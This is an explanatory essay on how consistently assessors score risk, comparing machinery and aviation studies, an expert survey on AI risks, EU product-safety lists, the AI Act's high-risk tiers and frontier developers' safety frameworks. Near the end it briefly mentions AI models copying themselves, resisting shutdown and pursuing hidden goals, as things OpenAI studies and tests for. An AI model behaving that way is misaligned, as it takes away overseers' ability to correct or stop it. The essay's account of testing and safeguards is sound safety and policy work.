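A developer's legal duties shouldn't depend on who scores its model. Product regulators accept that assessors will sometimes reach different risk levels, so the EU's guidelines recommend discussing a result with colleagues, and a country that disagrees with another's alert has to explain why. These rules help people deal with disagreement, but they don't measure how large it is.

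The European Commission's *Risk assessment and management* describes a 2021 exercise in which ten market surveillance authorities from eight countries tried to make their assessments more consistent. The Commission calls the choice of injury scenario and probabilities subjective. The authorities found it especially hard to assess risks from fire and explosion, radiation, chemicals, and novel products such as drones and internet-connected devices. Recurring problems included missing test reports and a lack of expertise in certain products, both of which seem likely with a new AI model.

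The authorities then assessed some of the difficult products together, with help from a technical expert. This is a good way to reach an agreed answer, but it can't show how much their assessments would have differed if each had worked alone. To measure that, researchers need several people to assess the same case separately.

Researchers in machinery safety have tested how closely assessors agree, using methods that combine severity and probability, as the EU's consumer product method does. Their results are only indirect evidence about consumer products, because the machinery scales they tested mostly use words such as "unlikely", while the EU method uses numerical bands and a chain of steps.

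### One set of machines, 31 tools

Some disagreement comes from the scoring tool rather than the assessor. In a 2012 comparison, Gauthier and colleagues applied 31 tools to the same 20 dangerous situations, such as a worker cutting a hot plastic panel without gloves. Two research teams scored the situations independently and settled their few discrepancies by discussion, so the remaining differences were mostly between the tools.

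The tools had different numbers of risk levels, so the researchers converted each level into a percentage of the tool's maximum. On a tool with three levels, for example, the lowest counted as 33% and the highest as 100%. The average risk across the 20 situations ranged from 37.5% on the most lenient tool to 91.7% on the strictest.

This conversion skews percentages upward, because a three-level tool can't score below 33%. But that doesn't explain the gap between the two tools. The gap would be even wider if the lowest level counted as zero, with averages of about 17% and 88%.

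In 16 of the 20 situations, at least one tool gave its lowest risk level and another gave its highest. In one of the milder situations, eleven tools gave their lowest level and four gave their highest.

The design of the tools explains some of this. The most lenient one reserves its top severity level for accidents with several deaths, which industrial machines seldom cause. The strictest one adds separate scores for exposure, avoidance and the chance of a hazardous event, so constant exposure counts as much as the highest possible chance of such an event. A tool from an American guide to consumer product safety was near the middle, with an average of 68.4%.

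If AI developers could each choose a scoring tool, two of them could use their tools correctly and still put identical models at opposite ends of the scale. A developer could also try several tools and keep the most convenient result. A regulator can prevent both problems by requiring everyone to use the same tool, as the EU did for products, but assessors using the same tool can still reach different results.

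### One set of tools, 25 people

Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, tested this with 25 practitioners, including industry advisers, maintenance and safety staff, and specialist engineers. Each practitioner applied six severity scales and five probability scales to four of the situations from the earlier research, using the same picture and written description of each machine. Each session took about three hours.

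In one situation, a worker changes a tool on a lathe with his back to a robot. He is there for ten minutes, twice a shift. If the robot's controller fails, the robot could start moving and hit him, causing fractures, concussion or death. All the practitioners chose the same level on four of the six severity scales.

The practitioners agreed much less about probability. Depending on the scale, between 33% and 54% of them chose the most popular level. They knew from the description that the controller wasn't a special safety model and had no recorded failures, but they had to estimate its failure rate themselves, as an assessor would for most steps in an AI scenario.

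The researchers deliberately included some scales with flaws, such as vague terms, overlapping definitions or gaps between levels. On the flawed scales, an average of 83% of practitioners chose the most common severity level, but only 49% chose the most common probability level. On the scales with no identified flaw, the averages were 89% for severity and 46% for probability.

These percentages are easy to understand, but they depend on the number of levels. If 25 people guess at random on a scale with two levels, the larger group will contain about 58% of them on average. With six levels, the largest group will contain only about 27%. The table compares some of the results with random guessing:

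| Scale | Levels | Chose the most common level | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: "slight" or "serious" | 2 | 90% | 58% |
| Severity: from the US consumer product guide | 3 | 89% | 43% |
| Severity: no flaw identified | 4 | 89% | 35% |
| Probability: "low", "medium" or "high" | 3 | 52% | 43% |
| Probability: no flaw identified | 6 | 46% | 27% |

The two scales with three levels give the fairest comparison. The practitioners agreed far more than they would have by guessing on severity, but only slightly more on probability. So the number of levels can't explain why they agreed less on probability.

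Removing the flaws from the probability scale didn't visibly help either. Two flawed five-level scales got 47% and 51%, roughly the same as the supposedly flawless one, compared with about 30% from random guessing. The supposedly flawless scale was also unclear, because it defined probability over the "life cycle" and several practitioners didn't know whether this meant the life of the machine or the time the worker was exposed.

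On the scales with no identified flaw, two practitioners picked at random would have agreed about severity roughly 80% of the time and about probability at most 40% of the time.

These figures don't show whether the most common answer was right, and they count a disagreement of one level the same as a disagreement of three. A crude scale can also produce high agreement, as the two-level severity scale did by putting a fracture in the same category as a death. Many of the practitioners found that scale too restrictive, even though they mostly agreed on the answer.

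### Easy cases and unnoticed gaps

The practitioners agreed most about the severity of very mild and very bad injuries. They agreed less about an automated vehicle that could bruise someone or cause a simple fracture. For that case, no more than 68% chose the same level on five of the six severity scales.

Assessors of frontier AI would probably agree closely on the EU's severity levels, because nearly every scenario would score 4, the highest level. On a scale with seven levels for different numbers of deaths, most AI scenarios would fall below the top level, and assessors would probably disagree about severity too.

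People also disagreed without noticing why. Four of the five probability scales didn't state a period, so one person could have estimated the chance of an accident in a year while another estimated it over the machine's whole life. Gauthier and colleagues found that only 3 of 412 comments on the probability scales mentioned the missing period.

An AI scoring form should therefore state the period each probability covers instead of relying on assessors to ask. Suppose two assessors agree that a model causes a certain kind of attack about once in 100 years. If one gives the chance for a month and the other the chance for a year, their answers will differ by a factor of about twelve, which is more than a whole band on most of the EU's scale.

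### Experienced assessors, five months apart

Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, tested whether individual assessors score risks consistently. They asked 44 analysts to score six risks in an airbag factory, including noise, crushing and being hit by a forklift truck. The analysts used four methods, including the Fine method, which Kinney later built on. All of them worked from the same descriptions, and the researchers had documented the tasks with pictures and videos.

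To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Carvalho and Melo considered anything below 0.6 low. For the final risk levels, alpha was between 0 and 0.3, so the analysts disagreed at least 70% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed more on severity, where alpha was between 0.25 and 0.5, than on the other factors, such as likelihood and exposure.

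Alpha can be low even when assessors mostly agree, if most of them give nearly every case the same level. On the two simplest methods, more than 80% of the analysts' severity scores agreed for three of the six risks. But when scores barely vary between cases, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and alpha corrects for this. That makes alpha a useful check on a tier system, because a rule couldn't get a high value simply by putting almost every model in one tier.

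Five months later, 39 of the analysts scored the same risks again. They agreed more with their own earlier risk levels than they had with one another's, but alpha was still only between 0.2 and 0.6. Differences in training or values therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, because each analyst had looked at the same evidence both times.

The 28 analysts with practical experience agreed with each other about as little as the 16 without it, and experts in the methods agreed no more than the rest. The groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a panel of senior people will produce consistent scores.

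Karanikas and Kaspers found a similar problem in aviation. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, they asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to give the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and a risk level for each of twelve real events. Even these specialists reached only low to moderate agreement.

A second study in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots. Only four of them were reliable enough to use as experts. Karanikas and Kaspers argue that airlines should stop treating experience as proof of expertise in judging risk. Years of flying may teach a pilot how to handle an engine failure but not how to estimate how often one happens.

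### How far experts differ on AI

AI experts have much less experience of the harms they are asked to judge. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 24 AI risks, experts mostly placed the expected harm around the middle level, "substantial", but disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical rate to start from, such as misaligned AI or dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime.

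An average severity score can hide this kind of disagreement. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* multiplies each severity level, from 1 to 5, by the probability an expert gave it, then adds up the results. The expected severity is 3 if an expert is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm, and also 3 if an expert sees a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. These two experts would appear to agree, but they would probably want very different safeguards.

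The study's published ranges are also easy to misread. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 21.5% on average, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes the uncertainty about the panel's average. It gets narrower as more experts join, even if they disagree just as much. We can estimate the spread between individual experts by working backwards:

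standard deviation ≈ (width of the interval ÷ 3.92) × √(number of experts)

The interval is 9.5 percentage points wide, and 120 of the experts listed this risk as part of their expertise. That gives a standard deviation of about 27 points for their answers, or about 24 if a fifth of them didn't answer. For weapons and cyberattacks, where the average was 21.0%, the same calculation gives about 29 points.

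In both cases, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so the answers must be lopsided, with many low estimates and a smaller number of very high ones. If a regulator put a model in the top tier whenever an expert thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, the model's tier could easily depend on which expert the regulator asked.

The experts didn't produce a clear ranking either. The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When the experts each chose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had all agreed, the top three risks would each have received 100%, while random choices would have given every risk about 12.5%.

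Part of this spread probably arose because the experts pictured different policies, a possibility Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the experts to imagine a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and kept the description short so as not to influence the answers. The instructions for scoring a specific model should state which safeguards the assessor must assume, to avoid this problem.

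The estimates also depend on who is on the panel. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each of them rated only the risks in their own field. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but these were for a far worse catastrophe of about 800 million deaths, so comparing the two sets doesn't show how much lower forecasters would have gone on the same question. The Delphi answers also date from late 2025, so they don't reflect models released since.

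As in the machinery study, the experts agreed more at the extremes. They also rated how vulnerable groups such as AI users and developers were to each risk. The researchers counted a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. They found consensus on 81% of the pairings of group and risk rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". The rule itself doesn't explain this pattern, because it is easier to meet around a middle score, where "within one point" covers three of the five levels, than at the top, where it covers only two.

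In a tier system, agreement matters most in these middle cases. Assessors will probably agree that a small model that can't write working code belongs in the lowest tier, but models near a boundary are harder to place.

### Agreeing on the order

Assessors might agree on which model is more dangerous even if they disagree on how dangerous each one is. Researchers can test this with Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a ranking from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). *Expert-Based Risk Assessment for Flight Safety Using Kendall's W and Pearson's Chi-Square* (Petuhovs, 2025) uses it to check agreement among aviation experts.

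Suppose three assessors estimate the yearly chance that each of three models contributes to a serious attack:

| Assessor | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

They never give a model the same probability, and the highest and lowest estimates for each model differ by a factor of 100. But they all rank the models in the same order. The formula is

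W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

where m is the number of assessors and n is the number of models. To find S, we add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total, square the differences and add them together. Here the rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one assessor swapped Models A and B, the totals would be 4, 5 and 9, and W would fall to 0.78.

A ranking alone can't determine tiers, so an authority would also need to place at least one of the models in a tier by some other means.

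### What might reduce disagreement

Clearer definitions can help assessors agree on severity. In the 2018 machinery study, one four-level scale used the term "minor injury" in both of its lowest levels, and an average of 70% of practitioners chose the most common level. On the four-level scale with no identified flaw, the average was 89%. Carvalho and Melo also suggest that clear descriptions explain why their analysts agreed so well about the severity of some risks.

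In the machinery study, definitions improved agreement much less for probability than for severity, but all of the study's probability scales used words. The practitioners could therefore have agreed on the facts and still disagreed about what "remote" or "possible" meant. Numerical bands remove that ambiguity, and a stated period makes clear what length of time the probability covers. Assessors could still disagree about how often a controller fails or an attack succeeds, so numbers alone probably won't make them agree on probability as closely as on severity.

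Averaging several assessors' estimates can reduce random error. Suppose each person's estimate is typically ten times too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If we average four estimates on a logarithmic scale, the typical error falls to a factor of about three. That could prevent many one-band mistakes. Averaging doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake, such as underestimating how quickly attackers will adopt a new model.

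The assessors should score separately before they talk. Otherwise, nobody outside the group can tell how far apart its members were before they agreed on an answer. The Delphi study collected individual answers in each of its three rounds, and Saeri and colleagues report that the sharp disagreement about catastrophes remained at the end.

Groups can also disagree with each other, even after training. Before their comparison of tools, researchers in Quebec helped develop courses on machinery risk, which more than 560 people attended over 16 sessions. Gauthier and colleagues mention that groups on these courses got different results when they estimated the risk of the same tasks on the same machinery. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have disagreed even more without the training.

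Karanikas and Kaspers recommend more specific training, in published methods for making expert judgements. This seems more promising than general experience, though their study didn't test whether it works. An AI regulator could also ask assessors to predict results that will soon be known, such as how often a new model will complete a simulated cyberattack. The regulator could then give more weight to assessors with a good record, although success at predicting test results might not carry over to predicting real disasters.

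Reference cases could correct for differences in how strict assessors are. The EU exercise in 2021 produced guidance with eight worked cases, including overheating products, ultraviolet radiation and drones. For AI, a regulator could publish full scores for a few well-known models and ask assessors to place each new model above or below them. This would make use of any agreement among assessors about which models are riskier. In the example with three assessors, an agreed score for Model B would also settle the scores for A and C, because each assessor thinks A is ten times riskier than B and C is ten times safer. The reference scores could still be wrong, and assessors would need new cases as models changed.

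Publishing the reasoning can show what people disagree about, even if it doesn't bring them to agree. In the Delphi study, some experts considered harm from misaligned goals implausible because they doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. Others thought models could carry out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2030. Debating whether an attack might cost $1 billion or $10 billion would do little to help these experts, because they disagree about an earlier step. A test of whether models pursue hidden goals could change some of their minds.

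More evidence can't settle every dispute. Saeri and colleagues distinguish factual disagreements, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as who should be responsible for it. Weighing deaths against the loss of democratic government is also a value judgement, so lawmakers should make it once, in the definition of the severity levels, instead of leaving it to each assessor.

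A regulator also needs a rule for when assessors still disagree about the tier. Using the highest score would be cautious, but with enough assessors, one unusually worried person could put every model in the top tier. The median is harder for one person to move, but it ignores a minority who may have noticed something important. As a compromise, the regulator could use the median to set the tier and require a further test whenever, say, a quarter of the assessors choose a stricter tier.

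Before tying legal duties to these scores, a regulator could repeat the machinery experiment with AI. It could give 25 assessors the same evidence about four models and have them work separately. Two of the four could be the same model, offered once as a monitored service and once as a free download, to check whether assessors notice the difference in exposure. If each session again took three hours, the test would need about 75 hours of the assessors' time.

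## Lists that replace scoring, in product safety and in the EU AI Act

Assessors disagree most about probability, so product safety authorities sometimes skip estimating it. The EU and Britain both publish lists of products and defects that count as a serious risk without being scored individually. The EU's AI Act also uses lists, but it treats what they leave out quite differently.

### The EU's presumption of serious risk

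Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, authorities presume a serious risk when there is "well-documented evidence" that a feature of a product consistently leads to one. The regulation gives six cases:

- small parts in toys or childcare products for children under three, including parts that come off
- highly flammable fancy dress costumes for children
- highly flammable children's nightwear and nightwear fabrics
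- childcare articles that could cause drowning
- drawstrings at the head, neck or upper chest of young children's clothes
- electrical products with defective components that could cause a shock or a fire

These are examples, so other features with equally good evidence can qualify too.

Suppose a teddy bear's eye has a 1/10 chance of coming off, a toddler then has a 1/10 chance of putting it in their mouth, and the chance of choking to death after that is 1/50. The combined probability is 1/5,000, which is a serious risk at severity 4. Another assessor who puts the last step at 1/500 gets 1/50,000, which is only a high risk. With the presumption, assessors only have to test whether the eye comes off by pulling it, because the regulation has already settled the rest of the scenario.

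The presumption also covers products that contain a banned chemical or too much of a restricted one, products that the company or an online marketplace has called a serious risk, and products that a company has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn. A final, broader ground covers probable harms at severity level 3 or 4 when users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves, or when the company hasn't properly told them how. The danger must also be inherent in the product's hazard. Assessors still have to judge severity under this ground, but checking precautions replaces most of the work of estimating probability.

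A presumption can produce a very different result from the risk grid. The household appliance with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal fire was a low risk on the grid, even with ten million in use. If the cause is a defective electrical component, the presumption makes the risk serious. That seems right for ten million appliances, but the risk level would be the same if the maker had sold only forty.

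### Britain's shorter list

The UK government first published its list in October 2024. It covers illegal levels of chemicals and any fault in Category III protective equipment, which protects people from death or irreversible injury. Even a labelling error on such equipment can count as a serious risk. Someone who misreads the label on a safety harness, for example, may be relying on the harness to survive a fall.

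The list also names two products that OPSS, the British regulator, has assessed. One is a chainsaw disc for an angle grinder. Grinders run much faster than chainsaws and lack features such as a chain brake, so attaching the disc makes an otherwise safe grinder dangerous.

The other, which the UK government added in January 2026, is a product that props a bottle in a baby's mouth so that the baby can feed with little or no help. Newborns can't control the flow of milk or push the bottle away, and the result can be fatal. According to *PRISM*, OPSS found every such product it considered for very young babies to be dangerous. A warning label or a new shape doesn't help, because the danger comes from what the product is for. Scoring each new brand would therefore repeat work that OPSS has already done.

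British assessors can override the presumption. They should take into account anything they know of that makes the risk less than serious, particularly for chemicals, where the category is very broad. They still collect information about severity, the number of products and the people at risk, which they need to decide what to do. The guide encourages a full risk assessment where enough is known, as long as it doesn't delay urgent action.

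### What earns a place, and what it saves

For the clearest entries on both lists, the evidence is consistent from case to case, the harm is severe, and the people in danger can't do much to protect themselves. Babies and toddlers appear so often partly because they can't read a warning or untangle a drawstring.

Other entries are on the list for different reasons. Chemical limits are based on research into safe exposure that a local inspector could hardly repeat. When a company says its own product is a serious risk, the authority has little reason to spend time proving it.

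Estimating the risk once and reusing the result saves work. In explaining the presumption, the European Commission mentions statistics, earlier risk assessments and market surveillance results as possible evidence. Authorities can then send an alert without an individual assessment, which matters because they send thousands a year.

A list probably also prevents many disputes between countries, because they no longer have to agree on the chance that a child chokes. They can still disagree about whether a part is small, or whether a garment is for a young child, but these questions are easier to settle with a ruler or a size label. Countries would probably agree much more than machinery assessors did on probability, though the machinery studies didn't test lists.

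Product safety doesn't depend on the list being complete. Lawmakers can't write specific rules for every product that exists or may be developed, so the European Union's product safety law includes general rules to fill the gaps. An authority that finds a dangerous product missing from the list can still score it and reach "serious", though this takes longer.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

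An AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways, one of which is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an independent body to check the product.

The other way is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a published introduction to the Act, gives as examples AI tools that hire people, detect exam fraud or predict crimes.

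Both lists still require judgement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compares two AI systems meant to save energy in the home. One makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, and the other adjusts the heating to a household's habits. The first is a safety component if a fault in it could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The second isn't one, because a fault would only make the house cold or the bill higher. To tell them apart, someone has to work out a short harm scenario, and the Commission adds that the failure must be more than a theoretical possibility.

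For Annex III, an exemption calls for judgement. A system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. For example, software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify.

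According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines limit this exemption. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does more than preparation. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies for the exemption.

A provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt, which gives it an incentive to describe the system modestly. It must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Product safety guidelines forbid manufacturers from using the scoring method to get just under the top level, but the AI Act's exemption encourages providers to make a similar argument.

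### Scoring when lawmakers write the list

The AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria. Many of them match factors that product assessors already use:

| What the Commission must consider | Closest factor in product safety |
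|---|---|
| How intense the harm could be | Severity |
| Whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome | Severity, which depends partly on recovery |
| Past harm, or significant concerns that harm is likely | Probability |
| How widely people use the system, and whether it can affect many of them | Exposure |
| Whether people can opt out or are in a vulnerable position | Ability to protect themselves |
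| How large and likely the benefits are | None in the risk grid |

The Commission must also consider the system's purpose, the data it uses, how autonomously it acts and whether existing law already controls the risk. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule is stricter than the product scale, where a bruise is rated level 1 because it soon heals.

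Scoring still takes place, but it happens when the Commission changes the list rather than when an inspector examines a system. This should make the results more consistent, because one body estimates the risk and everyone else applies its answer. However, a mistake affects every system with that use. The Act also contains no numbers, weights or grid for combining the criteria, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

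The Act's one fixed reference point is the existing list, since a new use must pose a risk at least as great as the uses already on it. This works a little like the reference cases that product authorities publish. But the Act doesn't say which existing use sets the standard. If a new use only has to match the least risky entry, a single low-risk entry could justify adding many others. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

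For frontier AI, a more important limit is that the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. None of them covers breaking into computers. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that helps keep infrastructure safe, but excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. However badly a model scored on severity, reversibility and the number of victims, the Commission couldn't use this power to list cyber-offence. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to change the law.

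Graded ratings can also follow a list. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method in which EU-funded AI researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. They don't use numerical scores or average the results across rights, so a mild effect on privacy can't cancel out serious discrimination. After the list decides which systems get the strictest duties, a method like this can help show where a particular system needs safeguards.

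### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

A list of uses works badly for general-purpose models, so the AI Act has a separate rule for them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

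training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. (For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only those.)

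Computing power is much more practical than a risk score because developers can estimate it before training starts, and two people with the same records should get nearly the same figure. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

The presumption is rebuttable, like the British product list. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It considers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users, among other things, and some of these are also factors in a graded score. Developers of models in this tier can use a voluntary code of practice to help them meet their duties.

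But the number measures neither harm nor exposure. Kimi K3.1 Pro took the same amount of computing power to train whether Moonshot kept its weights private or published them, so the presumption gives the same result either way. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models over time, while catching models that used a lot of computing power but are no longer close to the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

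### What changed in 2026

The AI Act itself didn't change in 2025. That November, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main dates for high-risk systems and added a ban:

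| Rules | Original date | Date that now applies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including the computing-power presumption | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

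The delay happened mainly because the technical standards that explain how to meet the detailed requirements for high-risk systems weren't ready, and it had little to do with the lists themselves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. Guidance on the lists was late too. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a post in the newsletter datalawgy, notes that the European Commission had to publish it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released a draft on 19 May. A list may be quick to apply, but companies still need to know what it means and what to do if their systems are on it.

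The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the old one could have classed too many systems as high-risk. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of the requirements for it will come through machinery law. The uses in Annex III, the criteria for changing them and the computing-power threshold stayed the same.

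Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. The criticism is fair for Annex III, since a use that didn't belong there in 2024 is still there. But the new definition of a safety component is a real correction, at least for products.

If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. It could therefore keep an old system on the market for years. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

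### Too broad and too narrow

Lists can cover too much or too little. The EU's product presumption is too broad when it covers every voluntary recall and withdrawal. Suppose a company notices that its ladders lack a maximum load label and withdraws them as a precaution. Read literally, the regulation presumes that the ladders pose a serious risk, although an assessor might have scored the risk as medium. The title of a law firm's note on the regulation, reuschlaw's *Recall without Product Risk*, sums up the problem. The rule could also discourage careful companies from acting early if they expect it to trigger an EU-wide alert.

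The AI Act's original list of banned practices was too narrow because it omitted "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The non-consensual sexual images that users made with Grok show how much harm an unlisted practice can cause. In the amending law, the European Union says such systems pose a severe risk and enable "abuse at scale". Other laws already covered some of this conduct, but the AI Act's ban on these systems began to apply only on 2 December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the Act's publication.

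The omission had worse consequences than a gap in the product safety list would have, because authorities could still score an unlisted product and reach the same result as listing it. Under the AI Act, authorities have some powers over any AI system that turns out to be dangerous, but they can't move an unlisted use into the high-risk tier by scoring it. That requires an amendment.

### How long an amendment takes

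The British product list is the easiest to change because it is government guidance, so OPSS can assess a product and add it without a vote in Parliament. The only addition so far came more than 15 months after the list first appeared, but that is better evidence of how often the government has changed the list than of how quickly it could.

The EU's product presumption took effect about 18 months after the expert group first met. The Commission adopted the regulation in August 2024, and Parliament and the Council then had time to object. In mid-November the Council was still considering whether to do so. Adding a single product might be faster, since those 18 months covered a whole new regulation.

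To add a use to Annex III, the Commission would have to gather evidence and draft a delegated act. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object. Either could extend that period by another three months, and it would end early if both said they had no objection. The power to change the Annex III list starts to apply on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the Commission adopted an addition that day and the objection period lasted the full three months, the new use would join the list in March 2028.

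Adding a new area or a new ban requires an ordinary law. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for the EU, and its ban on nudification apps applied four months later.

These times would be reasonable for drawstrings, which are as dangerous now as they were ten years ago. The risk from cyber-offence changes faster, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. A dangerous ability that was available only through a monitored service could therefore become free to download while Parliament and the Council were still deciding whether to object.

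## How frontier AI tiers are set today

Developers can change their own tiers faster than the EU can amend a list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, less time than the Digital Omnibus took to become law. These company policies determine how much testing and protection a new model gets before release. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all built on them.

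Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and a web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each capability it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI dropped its old "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. The table compares these levels with Anthropic's thresholds.

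| Capability | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | No threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | One threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and another for replacing scarce specialists in developing new ones |
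| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |

OpenAI has no levels for general autonomy. It lists a model's ability to carry out a long attack unaided, or to copy itself and resist shutdown, under "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't yet grade.

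Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it chose in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses harmful requests and gives it good tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower tests, such as laboratory studies. The committee also weighs other evidence, so test scores alone don't determine the level.

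OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. It has resolved at least one doubtful case by choosing the higher tier. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. The European Commission similarly advises product assessors to use the higher risk level when the result changes easily.

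A model rated High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For cyber-offence, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company. For a model rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In practice, a Critical rating has meant a partial halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and many other Astra workloads had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so the tier alone doesn't explain the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical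 rating on 1 September. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model broadly two days later with stronger protections. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

A Critical rating is therefore more like a list of work to finish before the sale than a sales ban. That may be reasonable if the safeguards are good, but outsiders can't tell from the tier's name whether they are.

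### Anthropic's thresholds and arguments

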